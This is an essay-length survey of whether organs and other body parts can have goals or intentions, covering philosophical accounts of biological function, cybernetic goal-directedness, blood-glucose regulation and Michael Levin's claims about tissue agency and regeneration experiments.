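# Can Organs and Other Parts of a Body Have Intentions? The Arguments, and the Comparison with Societies and AI Systems

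## What it could mean to say that an organ wants something

The question of whether a part of a living body can have goals or intentions belongs to two branches of philosophy. Philosophers of biology study what biologists mean by words such as "function", and philosophers of mind and action study what it takes to want something or to do it on purpose. The question comes up because people often describe parts of the body in terms of purpose. A physiology teacher says that the heart is for pumping blood, a hungry man says that his gut is telling him to eat, and an oncologist says that a tumour wants to spread. These sentences are easy to understand, but a speaker could be making a modest claim or an extravagant one, and we can't tell which from the words alone.

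William Harvey, the physician who worked out the circulation of the blood, called pumping the heart's "chief function", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) quotes. On the most cautious reading, this means only that hearts pump. A more natural reading is that pumping, out of all the things a heart does, is the one that helps explain why animals have hearts or how they stay alive. Someone might also mean that the heart works towards a steady circulation and compensates for disturbances. The words could also mean that the heart is trying to keep its owner alive, though hardly anyone intends this.

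The sentence about the gut sounds bolder, because telling is something people do. But it may mean only that signals from the stomach and intestine reach the brain and increase appetite. It may mean that those signals help keep the body's energy supply within limits. Or it may mean that the gut thinks the person should eat and is trying to persuade them. Saying that the tumour "wants to spread" can be shorthand for what tumours of that type usually do if untreated. It can also describe selection inside the body. Cells that divide and migrate readily leave more descendants, so in time they make up most of the tumour. Taken literally, it means that a lump of tissue has a desire.

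### Five claims of increasing strength

It helps to sort these readings into five claims, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mere effect | The thing makes something happen. | A beating heart makes a thumping sound. |
| Function | The thing is for something: one of its effects explains why it is there, or contributes to the working of the whole. | The heart pumps blood. |
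| Goal-directedness | Its behaviour keeps returning to an outcome after a disturbance (persistence) and reaches that outcome from different starting points (plasticity). | A mammal's body comes back to roughly the same temperature after a cold swim or a hard run. |
| Agency | The thing has goals and actions of its own. | A cat stalks a bird. |
| Intention | The thing is set on doing something, in a way that guides its action and fits with its beliefs, its means and its other plans. | A woman intends to see the dentist on Friday, and so turns down an invitation to lunch. |

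Establishing one of these claims does not establish the next. An organ has many effects, and even the useful ones need not be functions. Noses hold up glasses, and the sound of the heart helps a doctor with a stethoscope, but neither effect is the organ's function. Most philosophers who offer an account of function want it to exclude effects that are useful only by accident.

A body part can also have a function without being goal-directed. Tooth enamel protects the softer material underneath simply by being hard, and it does not grow back when it wears away. So enamel has a function, although nothing in its behaviour is directed at an outcome.

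Goal-directedness is harder to distinguish from agency. In the 1940s the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues proposed that purposive behaviour, in both animals and machines, is behaviour controlled by feedback, meaning that the system uses its past errors to correct its course. By that standard a room thermostat has a goal, but few people would say that it acts. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, grant that the two ideas can differ, and mention evolutionary trends, which might count as directed towards an end although no agent pursues it. Within organised biological systems, however, they treat "agency" and "goal directedness" as synonyms. Other writers require more of an agent than persistence and plasticity, and they disagree about how much more, so any statement that something "is an agent" needs to specify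 which account of agency it uses.

Some behaviour falls between agency and intention. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt observed that a spider walking across a table directly controls the movements of its legs, and that those movements are directed at getting it from one place to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* adds the example of a person's fingers idly letting go of a sweet wrapper without the person noticing. Both are action in a fairly weak sense. In much of what people do, they also weigh their options, adopt a goal as a result, and know without looking what they are doing and why. In a newer entry for the same encyclopedia, also titled *Action*, Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum draw similar distinctions between a fire, which is active with respect to the log it burns, ants, which build a nest, and human beings, who knit sweaters and protest against injustice.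 They trace the special status of human action to a tradition that goes back to Plato and Aristotle, and they warn that other traditions, including some Buddhist and Daoist thought, do not share its assumptions about selves and reasons.

The order is one of strength only. A stronger claim does not always contain the weaker ones. A stamp collector fully intends to complete a set, and there need be no biological function that completing it serves. A tumour might turn out to spread with great persistence without spreading being what the tumour is for. (Researchers do sometimes write of the normal functions of a cancer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this habit causes trouble for accounts of function that need to tell working properly from malfunctioning.)

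### Wanting, intending, and being about something

None of the five claims uses the word "want", which is the word people use of tumours and is weaker than "intend". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), an intention involves a commitment that even one's strongest desire does not. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, give the example of a man who would like clean teeth and believes he needs a dentist to get them. He can go on like that for months, and he starts moving towards the dentist only when he intends to go. So even if someone could show that an organ had a desire, they would still have to show that it intended anything.

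Intention takes three forms. A writer may intend to finish an article by the end of the month, she may be typing with the intention of producing an opening sentence, and she may be typing intentionally rather than pressing the keys by accident. Philosophers disagree about how these forms are related, and in particular about whether all three depend on a state of mind.

"Intentionality" is a technical term for the property of being about something. It is separate from the ideas above, though its resemblance to "intention" has misled many readers. Franz Brentano introduced the idea into modern philosophy in the late nineteenth century. The word goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the image behind it is of the mind as a bow that can be aimed at different targets. A belief about dinosaurs has intentionality, as does a fear of dogs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*,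 the words and pictures that people use to convey their thoughts have it too. A map of Paris, for example, is about Paris but has no intentions. Intentions also have intentionality, since one always intends to do something, but they differ from other states of mind in the part they play in bringing about action. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intentionality (1998) describes its link with ordinary intending as merely peripheral.

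The distinction matters for organs because much of physiology concerns signals. Suppose that nerve impulses from the stomach vary with how full it is, and that someone makes a good case that the impulses are therefore about its fullness. That conclusion would be contested, and it would be no evidence that the stomach intends to do anything, just as the fact that a fuel gauge's reading is about petrol is no evidence that the gauge wants petrol.

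None of the five claims mentions consciousness, and philosophers dispute whether the stronger ones require it. John Searle at first treated consciousness and intentionality as separate. Klawitter explains his reasons: a person can be anxious about nothing in particular, which is a conscious state without an object, and she has many beliefs she is not thinking about, which have objects but are not conscious. In a 1992 passage that Kriegel quotes, Searle added that only a being that could have conscious intentional states could have intentional states at all. The two positions are compatible, since a belief may be unconscious as long as the believer is the sort of being that can be conscious. Anyone who accepts Searle's condition and thinks that a liver could not be conscious can rule out intentions in the liver without examining what livers do, which those who reject the condition would have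 to examine.

### The person and the parts

Deciding to have lunch is something a woman does, while the emptying of her stomach and the change in the level of a hormone in her blood are things that happen in her. Philosophers call descriptions of the whole person or animal *personal*, and descriptions of what happens in the parts that make its actions possible *subpersonal*. Both kinds can be true of the same lunch. She ate because she was hungry and had half an hour free, and also because certain signals reached her brain and certain muscles contracted.

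Grammar doesn't reliably show whether a person is acting or passive. She is the subject of the verb when she coughs, sneezes, blinks or blushes, though she is usually passive in all of these. Raising her arm is more complicated. The muscles have to contract before the arm goes up, and on some theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews in its older entry on action, the contraction is also an action because it is aimed at getting the arm to move. But even on those theories the action is hers, and nobody in that debate proposes that the biceps makes a decision.

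"The gut tells you to eat" mixes personal and subpersonal description. The processes in the intestine are subpersonal, but "you" refers to a person, and "tells" makes the intestine sound like a person too. It is disputed whether verbs such as "tell" and "decide" can apply to a body part in their ordinary sense, and the fact that physiologists find them useful does not settle the question.

### Having a goal, and acting as if one had it

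Biologists find the language of goals useful, and they can defend using it. Bourrat and Barron distinguish teleology, which is really having a goal, from teleonomy, which is acting as if one had a goal. Many biologists insist that they only ever mean teleonomy. When they write that bacteria seek nutrients, they mean that bacteria behave as though they had goals. A *teleonomic explanation* uses the language of goals as shorthand, without claiming that the system really has a goal.

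The shorthand "the heart is for pumping blood" is enough for many purposes, though it leaves out nearly all the detail of how the heart works. A full step-by-step account, which Bourrat and Barron call an algorithmic explanation, would fill a book. It would have to cover how imperfect fluids flow through elastic vessels, how muscles contract at the molecular level, and how nerves and synapses work.

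Whether an explanation mentions goals is thus a separate question from whether the thing explained is even a candidate for having them, and all four combinations occur. Biologists explain a cheetah's hunting by its need for food, and the cheetah is a good candidate for having goals. They also give purely mechanical accounts of how a bacterium regulates its genes, though the bacterium is a candidate as well. An ordinary biochemical pathway is not a candidate, and its textbook explanation mentions no goals. A gene is a poor candidate too, on Bourrat and Barron's view, yet evolutionary biologists explain a lot by treating genes as if they aimed to copy themselves. So neither the success of an explanation in terms of goals nor the completeness of a mechanical one settles whether the thing has goals.

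*Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* calls the as-if approach methodological teleology and traces it to Immanuel Kant, who held that judgments of purpose guide our inquiry into living things without telling us how nature is in itself. The best-known recent work along similar lines is Daniel Dennett's. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do: from its physics, from what it is designed to do (the *design stance*), or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the *intentional stance*). Dennett thinks we are entitled to adopt a stance mainly because it helps us predict and explain what the system does. Somebody who agrees with him will see less difference between really having a goal and acting as if one had it than somebody who thinks that a goal must be some further fact about the system.

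### Why biologists distrust purposes, and why some want them back

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave four reasons for the distrust of talk about purpose. Such talk seemed to bring in a special life force and to let a future outcome cause a present event. For both reasons it clashed with mechanical explanation, and it also attributed minds to things that have none. Others complained that nobody could test it. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh offered biologists the word "teleonomic" so they could keep describing living things as directed towards ends without suggesting that the ends caused anything. Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, trace the word from the 1960s and 1970s, when it was popular and Mayr and Jacques Monod each gave it a different meaning, through its later decline. Pittendrigh used it for a real feature of organisms, which is a stronger claim than the "as if" that Bourrat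 and Barron mean by it.

The decline came partly because philosophers had made purposes look less alarming. Natural selection explains why animals have hearts by what earlier hearts did, so biologists can say what a heart is for without putting an effect before its cause. Some now want to go further. In 2020 Dennett and the biologist Michael Levin wrote that engineers have had a sober science of goal-directed mechanisms since the 1940s and that biologists should catch up. Levin is among those who describe cells and tissues, as well as whole organisms, as agents. Others firmly reject that claim.

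Levin and Dennett call the reluctance *teleophobia*, an irrational fear of goal-directed language. Bourrat and Barron agree that the fear exists and name an opposite error, *teleophilia*, the habit of ascribing goals to anything. With organs, this usually means crediting a part with something that belongs to the whole, such as inferring that a heart strives to survive because the animal does. Talk of goals can also mislead when the goal is wrong. Biologists once thought a worker bee's role was to serve the queen, and so overlooked how much the workers collectively control her.

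Refusing all such talk has drawbacks too. It makes descriptions longer, because any mention of the heart would have to include the fluid dynamics, and it also makes research harder. A researcher who supposes that a structure is for something expects it to have certain properties and can check whether it does. An anatomist who refuses on principle to ask what an unfamiliar gland is for gives up one of the easiest ways to form hypotheses about it.

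## Function and goal-directedness: what an organ is for and what it regulates

An organ has many effects, and only some of them can be what it is for. An unfamiliar gland takes up room, gives off heat, uses oxygen and presses on whatever lies next to it, and it may also release a hormone. An anatomist needs some way to tell which of these effects are its function. Philosophers usually test theories of function on the heart, because its function is not in doubt. The heart pumps blood and also thumps, and a theory should explain why only the pumping is its function. A harder test is a heart too malformed to pump. Most people would say that this heart fails to do its job, which implies that an organ can have a function it doesn't perform.

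In 1959, Carl Hempel proposed that circulation is the function of the heartbeat because it secures conditions that the organism needs in order to work properly, such as a supply of nutrients. Heart sounds don't secure any such conditions. Hempel also wanted the function to explain why animals have hearts, but he could not show that it did, as Cummins recounts in *Functional Analysis* (1975). Hempel thought of an explanation as a deduction, and the fact that an animal's blood circulates doesn't imply that it has a heart, because an artificial pump would circulate the blood too. Ernest Nagel's version, which holds that the organ is necessary for the process, has a different problem. The function of Cummins's left kidney is to remove waste from his blood, but he doesn't need that kidney as long as the right one is healthy.

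Some later philosophers kept Hempel's aim of explaining why a part is there and looked for a better sort of explanation, while others gave up that aim. According to The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions*, the selected effects account, which keeps the aim, and the causal role account, which drops it, have dominated the literature since the 1980s. A more recent account is meant to combine the advantages of both.

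### Selected effects

Larry Wright revived Hempel's aim in a 1973 article. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) judges that much of the later literature refines that article. On Wright's definition, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump, and blood circulates because the hearts are there. Thumping is also a consequence of having a heart, but it is not why animals have hearts. The definition also fits artefacts. *Function and Teleology* gives the example of windscreen wipers, which are on the car because they clear water from the glass.

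Wright did not limit what "because" could mean, and Christopher Boorse used this to construct a counterexample. He imagined a scientist whose laboratory hose springs a leak. The escaping gas knocks the scientist out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there. Both of Wright's clauses are true, yet nobody thinks the leak is for knocking out scientists.

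Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander dealt with such cases by specifying the cause. On their account, the function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier instances of it. A heart exists because of what ancestral hearts did, not because of its own pumping. Animals whose hearts pumped blood well left more offspring, and the offspring inherited the means of building hearts. Those ancestral hearts also thumped, but thumping isn't the heart's function because it presumably didn't affect how many offspring the animals left. The leak in the hose has no function because it has no ancestors.

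This account works best for the malformed heart. Such a heart descends from hearts that selection favoured for pumping, so its function is to pump even if it cannot. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, stresses that the processes which build a device sometimes work under abnormal conditions, and the device may then lack the structure it needs to perform its function. We can therefore say that the heart is *supposed* to pump without implying that anyone intended it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a defining feature of selection-based accounts, which ground claims about function in natural selection rather than in psychological notions such as design and intention.

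A familiar objection to defining function by natural selection is that Harvey announced the heart's function in 1616 and cannot have been talking about natural selection. Defenders reasonably reply that they are saying what functions are, not what Harvey had in mind, just as a chemist who says that water is H₂O is not describing what people in Harvey's time thought water was.

Another objection seems to me harder to answer, and Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, press it.

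If an organ's function depends only on its history, we can know the function without knowing anything about what the organ contributes now. An organ that lost its use long ago would keep its function, while something vital that an organ began doing recently would not count as a function. Yet physiologists seem able to find out what an organ is for by studying living animals. Defenders of the selected-effects view reply that present usefulness is too loose a standard because it doesn't distinguish what a part is for from what it happens to be good for.

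### Causal roles

Cummins thinks that the attempt to explain why the heart is there was a mistake from the start. Someone who asks why a sundial has an upright piece can be told that it casts a shadow which shows the time. This is a good answer because it gives the reason of whoever put the piece there. But suppose that the "sundial" is really a lump of stone that fell from a ruined building and stuck in a mosaic, and that local people have told the time by it for centuries. Showing the time is now its function, but it is not why the stone is there. Nobody put hearts in animals for a reason either, so Cummins concludes that citing their function cannot explain their presence. (A selected-effects theorist will reply that hearts differ from the stone, because the pumping of earlier hearts did help to cause the later ones.)

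According to Cummins, functions explain how a larger system manages to do something. An assembly line, in his comparison, can produce a car because each worker or machine can perform a simpler task and the tasks are done in a certain order. The function of each worker or machine is the task that helps explain how the line produces a car. Likewise, the heart functions as a pump relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and waste, provided that the analysis is adequate and appeals to the heart's capacity to pump.

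Cummins does not rule out in principle that the heart has the function of thumping. If psychologists explained some disposition by appeal to the regular thump, he says, it would not even sound odd to call the heart a noise-maker. He worries more about a trivial analysis, in which the whole circulatory system makes a noise and the heart supplies the throb in it, which would seem to give the heart the function of throbbing. He thinks an analysis is worth giving to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity of the whole and different in kind from it, and that the organisation of the parts explains much of that capacity. Explaining a noise by smaller noises does badly on all three counts. But he admits that these are matters of degree, so he can call talk of a throbbing function strained and pointless, but not false.

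The malformed heart is a harder case for Cummins, because his definition requires that a thing be able to perform its function, and this heart can't pump. He allows that a useless safety device has the function of preventing accidents if its designer intended it to prevent them, but hearts have no designer. He can therefore say that hearts in general function as pumps, but not that this one has that function and is failing at it.

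The account also counts very many things as functions. Cummins's kind of analysis applies well to a tumour's capacity to spread: some cells break down the surrounding tissue, others attract blood vessels, and the spread depends on how these activities fit together. Relative to that analysis, parts of the tumour have functions, even though the result may kill the patient. An oncologist may find it useful to talk this way, but that gives no reason to think that spreading is good for anything, or that the tumour is trying to do it.

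### Parts that maintain what maintains them

Mossio and his co-authors start from systems that keep themselves going. A candle flame produces heat, which vaporises the wax, draws in oxygen and keeps the temperature high enough for burning. The burning therefore continues partly because of what it does. They call this circular dependence *closure*. They don't think closure is enough for functions, because everything in the flame contributes to the same pattern. A living cell, by contrast, builds distinct structures that contribute in different ways. For instance, its membrane keeps the concentrations inside at suitable levels, while its DNA serves as a template for proteins.

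On their definition, a trait has a function when it meets these conditions:

- it contributes to maintaining the organisation of the system;
- that organisation produces and maintains the trait;
- the system contains different structures that contribute in different ways.

The heart qualifies because its pumping keeps the organism alive and the organism keeps the heart alive. The body needs oxygen but does not make it, so oxygen is merely useful and does not qualify. Like Cummins's definition, this one refers only to the present organism, but it is also meant to explain why the heart is there, since without the pumping the heart would soon be gone. It explains the heart's persistence better than its origin, because an embryo has to begin building a heart before there is any pumping to sustain it.

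Heart sounds normally contribute nothing to maintaining the body, so they have no function. But if a doctor hears something wrong and saves the patient, the sounds may acquire what Mossio and colleagues call a secondary function, since they then help to maintain the body that maintains the heart. Mossio and colleagues treat the nose's support of spectacles in the same way. Their theory therefore won't satisfy anyone who wants such effects excluded altogether.

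They classify the malformed heart as dysfunctional because the body produces it, but it does not contribute as hearts do in bodies of that kind. How much a dysfunction matters depends on the organ. A person whose eyes stop working can find other ways to get food and move about, but no one can live without some blood circulation.

Reproductive organs are difficult for this account to explain, because ovaries do not keep alive the woman whose body maintains them. Mossio and colleagues suggest that ovaries belong to a larger system, the succession of generations, which maintains itself through them. In 2009 they conceded that nobody had yet worked out a theory of such systems, and Saborido, Mossio and Moreno returned to the problem in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011). Other critics object that closure is too common, since it occurs in simple systems that nobody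 regards as alive.

We may not need to choose a single account of function. Several philosophers, including Millikan and Godfrey-Smith, have held that biologists use more than one concept of function. This seems right, because someone asking how hearts evolved needs different information from someone asking how a patient's circulation works.

### Purpose as the correction of error

Boorse defined a part's function as its contribution to the goals of the organism, chiefly survival and reproduction. This definition requires an account of goals that doesn't assume a mind, and he found one in the work of the early cyberneticists.

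The founding paper came out of a Second World War weapons project, in which Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of reducing the gap between how things are and how they should be. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth joined them in writing the paper.

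Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at some final condition. They argue that some machines do not behave purposefully. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock's hands do not move toward any final position. People can use a gun for a purpose, but they can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo does behave purposefully, because signals from the target alter its course as it moves.

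The feedback has to be *negative*, meaning that the system responds to its distance from the goal in a way that reduces that distance. (Positive feedback adds to the original signal, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound becomes a howl.) The torpedo turns because of where the target is now, so no future event has to cause a present one. Rosenblueth and colleagues point out that purpose in this sense is compatible with determinism.

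Feedback can fail through overcorrection. If a machine that follows a moving light turns too far, it receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots again, and may swing more and more widely until it loses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed something similar in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand seems steady at first but swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. In their example, the cerebellum has the function of helping the person carry out her purpose, which is to drink.

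They say that purposeful behaviour requires signals from the goal at some time, but they class a snake's strike as purposeful without feedback, because it is too fast for any signal to correct it once it has begun. Israel Scheffler raised a more serious difficulty in 1959. A cat can wait for a mouse at an empty hole, where there is no mouse to send signals, so being directed at a goal can't always consist in receiving signals from it. Regulation inside the body mostly avoids this problem, because the goal is a level of something, such as temperature, and the body detects the current level.

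### Why a ball in a bowl has no goal

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel asked what any self-regulating system must be like, whatever its mechanism. His example was human body temperature. When the surroundings get colder, blood vessels in the skin narrow and muscles shiver; when they get warmer, the vessels widen and the person sweats. If one variable changes in a way that would take the body out of its normal state, others change in ways that keep it in that state. More recently, the biologist Daniel McShea has taken persistence and plasticity to be the marks of goal-directed behaviour, and he treats both as matters of degree.

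Mossio and colleagues, following Mark Bedau, object that cybernetic definitions cannot separate systems that have goals from physical systems that merely settle into equilibrium. A simple example is a ball in a bowl. It has both marks, because it rolls back to the bottom when somebody pushes it up the side, and it does so from any point on the rim. Yet it would be odd to say that the ball has the goal of being at the bottom.

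Nagel's remedy was to require that the variables be independent of one another. In the ball's case, the variables are its distance from the bottom and the force pushing it back. Its weight and the slope of the bowl fix the force at every point, so a ball halfway up the side can't have the force it would have at the bottom. Temperature and sweating are independent in Nagel's sense. Sweating goes with heat in a healthy person because of the way the body works, but certain drugs stop people from sweating even when they are dangerously hot.

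Whether a system meets the requirement depends on which variables one picks. The position and speed of a ball can also vary independently, so a critic might say that Nagel excludes the ball only by choosing the force as a variable. That choice has some justification, because the force does the correcting. But thermostats still pass his test, since the temperature of a room and the output of its boiler can vary independently. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that returning to a preferred state is too permissive a test of agency. They observe that flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells all show stable or recurrent behaviour, but that the standards governing it have different origins. A person sets a thermostat's temperature, whereas a cell's standards come from what it needs to keep existing.

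Regulation also does not have to be beneficial. In long-standing high blood pressure, the reflex that steadies the pressure resets to the higher level and then corrects departures from it, even though that level is bad for the patient. So the fact that a body returns to a state does not show that returning to it is a function.

### Blood glucose: one loop, several organs

The regulation of blood glucose raises the question of where in the body a goal is located. When glucose rises, cells in the pancreas release more insulin, which causes muscle and fat to take up glucose and the liver to release less of it. When glucose falls, the pancreas releases less insulin and more glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose.

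The following calculation is illustrative and leaves out nearly all the physiology, including the delays. Suppose that a steady infusion of sugar would, with no correction, hold a person's blood glucose 6 mmol/L above its usual level. Call this disturbance *D*. Suppose also that the body lowers glucose in proportion to whatever excess remains, and call the strength of this correction *g*. If *E* is the remaining excess, then

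*E* = *D* − *gE*, and so *E* = *D*/(1 + *g*).

When *g* is 2, the excess is 6/3, or 2 mmol/L. The correction has removed the other 4, twice the remaining excess. When *g* is 0, nothing corrects the disturbance and the excess stays at 6. A stronger correction leaves a smaller excess, but a correction of this kind never removes it completely while the infusion lasts, because without an excess the correction would stop.

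The number *g* describes the pancreas and the other tissues together, not any single organ. Suppose that for each mmol/L of excess glucose the pancreas releases *a* extra units of insulin, and that each unit makes the other tissues lower glucose by *b* mmol/L. Then *g* is *a* multiplied by *b*.

| Condition | *a* (pancreas) | *b* (other tissues) | *g* | Remaining excess, mmol/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
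| Intact loop | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tissues respond half as strongly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The same, but the pancreas releases twice as much | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Pancreas releases no extra insulin | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Tissues do not respond | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A failure in the pancreas has the same effect on glucose as a failure in the other tissues that regulate it, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other. The loop as a whole therefore keeps glucose stable through disturbances, and it would be arbitrary to say that one of its organs has this as a goal.

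It is tempting to make an exception for the pancreas, because it does the sensing. People say that the thermostat controls the temperature, after all, and not the radiator. But a thermostat has a dial with a temperature on it, and the pancreas need not contain anything that stands for the correct level of glucose. It is enough that its cells release more insulin as glucose rises and that other tissues respond to insulin. Glucose then settles where these tendencies balance. If the liver starts to release more glucose, the balance shifts upwards although nothing in the pancreas has changed. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) raises a similar doubt about goals such as circulation: it is unclear how they could be physically encoded in genes or tissues so as to be part of the mechanism. (Levin, by contrast, makes much of set points in tissues.)

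Clusters of pancreatic cells in a dish still release insulin when someone adds glucose, but they no longer bring the glucose back to its usual level because there is no liver or muscle to respond. A person whose pancreas makes no insulin can restore the feedback loop by measuring her blood glucose and injecting the right dose. In this version of the loop, the patient does intend to lower her glucose, and her decisions do part of what her pancreas used to do.

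Bourrat and Barron reach a similar conclusion about organs by a different argument. To test whether something is a candidate for having goals, they imagine moving it to a random place in its normal environment and ask whether it would maintain itself and, where this applies, reproduce. Most whole organisms would, for a time. An organ would usually die unless a surgeon reconnected it to the blood supply and the other systems it depends on, so they conclude that organs are poor candidates. Their test is stricter than Nagel's, which a thermostat passes even though it cannot repair or reproduce itself.

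Not all regulation in the body works like the glucose loop. A kidney keeps its own blood flow fairly steady when the pressure of incoming blood changes, even after surgeons have cut its nerves. The sensing and correcting both happen inside the kidney, so on Nagel's account, or McShea's, it has some goal-directedness of its own. This falls well short of an intention, and Harry Frankfurt would ask whether the kidney guides the process or whether some mechanism inside it does. Regulating blood flow is also distinct from the kidney's function of removing waste.

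An organ can have a function without having a goal. The heart's function is to pump, and on any of the three accounts it can have that function without regulating the circulation. A feedback loop linking the brainstem, the heart, the blood vessels and stretch sensors in the arteries keeps blood pressure steady from moment to moment. A transplanted heart pumps even though the surgeon has cut the nerves that connected it to this loop, and a mechanical pump can do the same work at a constant speed with no feedback.

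## Is an organ an agent in its own right?

A kidney can hold its blood flow steady after surgeons have cut its nerves, and some biologists, of whom Michael Levin is the best known, would say that this alone makes it an agent. In *Cognition all the way down*, Levin and Dennett (2020) complained that biologists talk freely about functions while denying that this commits them to any purposes. In a passage that Mind Matters (2020) quotes, they list tissues and organs, along with brains, animals and swarms, as things that "form various kinds of minds" and can pursue bigger goals than a cell can.

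Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, develop the view at length. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is a system that can promote a goal. It need not be conscious, or even alive.
2. A system has a goal whenever the tools that people use on goal-seeking things, such as control theory and behavioural science, make it easier to predict and control.
3. Those tools work well on groups of cells that are building or repairing a body.
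4. Finding a chemical mechanism underneath doesn't count against this, because there is one underneath human thought too.
5. So groups of cells, including tissues and organs, can be agents, though of a much simpler kind than people.

The argument relies heavily on the criterion of prediction and control in step 2, which makes it an experimental question whether a system has a goal. To change what a clock does, you have to alter its mechanism. A trainer can change a dog's behavior with rewards, and a friend can change a person's by giving her a reason. Levin and Resnik place every system somewhere on this "spectrum of persuadability". They want experimenters to find a system's place by trying tools from different sciences and seeing which give the most control for the least effort. They accept that the result is fallible and depends partly on the observer.

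The criterion is broad enough that Levin and Resnik count a household thermostat as an agent, because it has persistence and plasticity, though they exclude a lump of granite. The kidney is then an agent too, but calling it one adds no information for someone who already knows that it regulates its own blood flow. If an agent must have goals *of its own*, in some sense in which a thermostat has none, then meeting this criterion does not make the kidney an agent.

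Levin also argues from continuity. Ion channels, neurotransmitters and other machinery of the brain are older than brains, and Levin and Resnik note that bacteria living together in films already signal to one another in similar ways. Every person was once a single egg cell, and Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, point out that embryology shows no step at which a blob of chemicals suddenly acquires a mind. This continuity is a good reason to expect borderline cases, but a weaker reason to think that everything earlier in the sequence has a small amount of what comes later. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, compare the evolution of flight. Birds evolved gradually from wingless dinosaurs, but saying that those dinosaurs could fly a little explains nothing about flight.

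### The size of a goal

Levin compares agents by the size of the goals they can pursue. He calls the limit of these goals a system's *cognitive light cone*, after the term in physics for the region of space and time that light from an event can reach. Pezzulo and Levin give a bacterium a very small cone, because it tracks only the concentration of sugar around it. A person can work to stabilise world food prices in a century she won't live to see. The goals of a single cell in the body extend over thousandths of a millimetre and a few minutes. Cells that share electrical signals can jointly pursue a much larger goal, such as restoring the shape of an injured limb in the axolotl, a kind of salamander. A cone can also be large in one dimension and small in another. A honey bee, for instance, navigates over long distances but may not look far ahead in time.

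We cannot measure the size of a goal until we know what the goal is, and behaviour often leaves that open. DiFrisco and Gawne observe that animals and plants tend persistently towards death from many different starting points, yet nobody thinks that dying is their goal. An organ's goal can be just as hard to identify. When the pancreas releases insulin, its goal might be a certain level of glucose in the blood that reaches it, a certain level throughout the body, or healthy eyes and nerves twenty years from now, since good control of glucose protects both. All three goals fit what the pancreas does, but they give it light cones of very different sizes.

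Levin and Resnik would answer that we should disturb the system and see what it corrects. Suppose an experimenter held glucose at its usual level in the blood reaching the pancreas while letting it rise everywhere else. Leaving aside the nerves and gut hormones that also act on the pancreas, we would expect the pancreas to do very little about the rise. The experiment can therefore help us distinguish between the candidate goals, but the result would support the smallest one, which is to keep glucose steady in the blood that reaches the pancreas. To show that an organ has a large goal, we would need a case in which it corrects something beyond the signals that reach it.

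### A leg, a head and a kidney tubule

The evidence that Levin finds most persuasive comes from animals that grow or regrow parts of themselves. An adult African clawed frog cannot replace a lost leg, and the stump usually grows only a spike of cartilage. Nirosha Murugan, Levin and their colleagues amputated a hind leg from each frog in three groups. In one group, they covered the wound for 24 hours with a silicone cap holding a silk-based gel that contained five drugs. A second group had the cap and gel without the drugs, and a third had no cap. Over the next 18 months, the frogs given the drugs regrew much of the leg, including bone, nerves and blood vessels, and used it to swim. Toes started to form at the end, but they had no bone.

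Levin and Resnik emphasise how little the experimenters had to do. The experimenters did not direct where individual cells went, and one day of treatment led to a year and a half of growth. Levin and Resnik take so large a result from so little effort as a sign that the experimenters were working with the system at the right level, in this case by prompting the cells' own ability to solve problems.

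A triggered developmental programme seems to explain the frog's leg equally well. The frog had already built that leg once, as a tadpole. The drugs were meant to reduce inflammation and scarring and to encourage growth, and within days the researchers detected activity in molecular pathways that build limbs in embryos. So the treatment may simply have removed an obstacle and restarted a process that the cells could already carry out. A small prompt can start a long, ordered process, as when pressing one button on a washing machine starts two hours of filling, heating, rinsing and spinning. Evidence of correction would count against a fixed sequence. An experimenter might look for it by removing part of the new leg halfway through and checking whether the rest of the growth compensated. Salamanders provide some evidence of this kind, since they regrow only as much of a limb as they have lost.

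The flatworm case is harder to explain as a restarted programme. Barium blocks channels through which potassium normally leaves cells, and a planarian flatworm placed in a barium solution soon loses its head. If it stays in the solution, it grows a new head that tolerates barium. Emmons-Bell and colleagues, also in Levin's laboratory, compared gene activity in adapted and ordinary heads. Pezzulo and Levin describe the worms as having found a handful of useful genes among tens of thousands, in response to a stress they had never met in their history.

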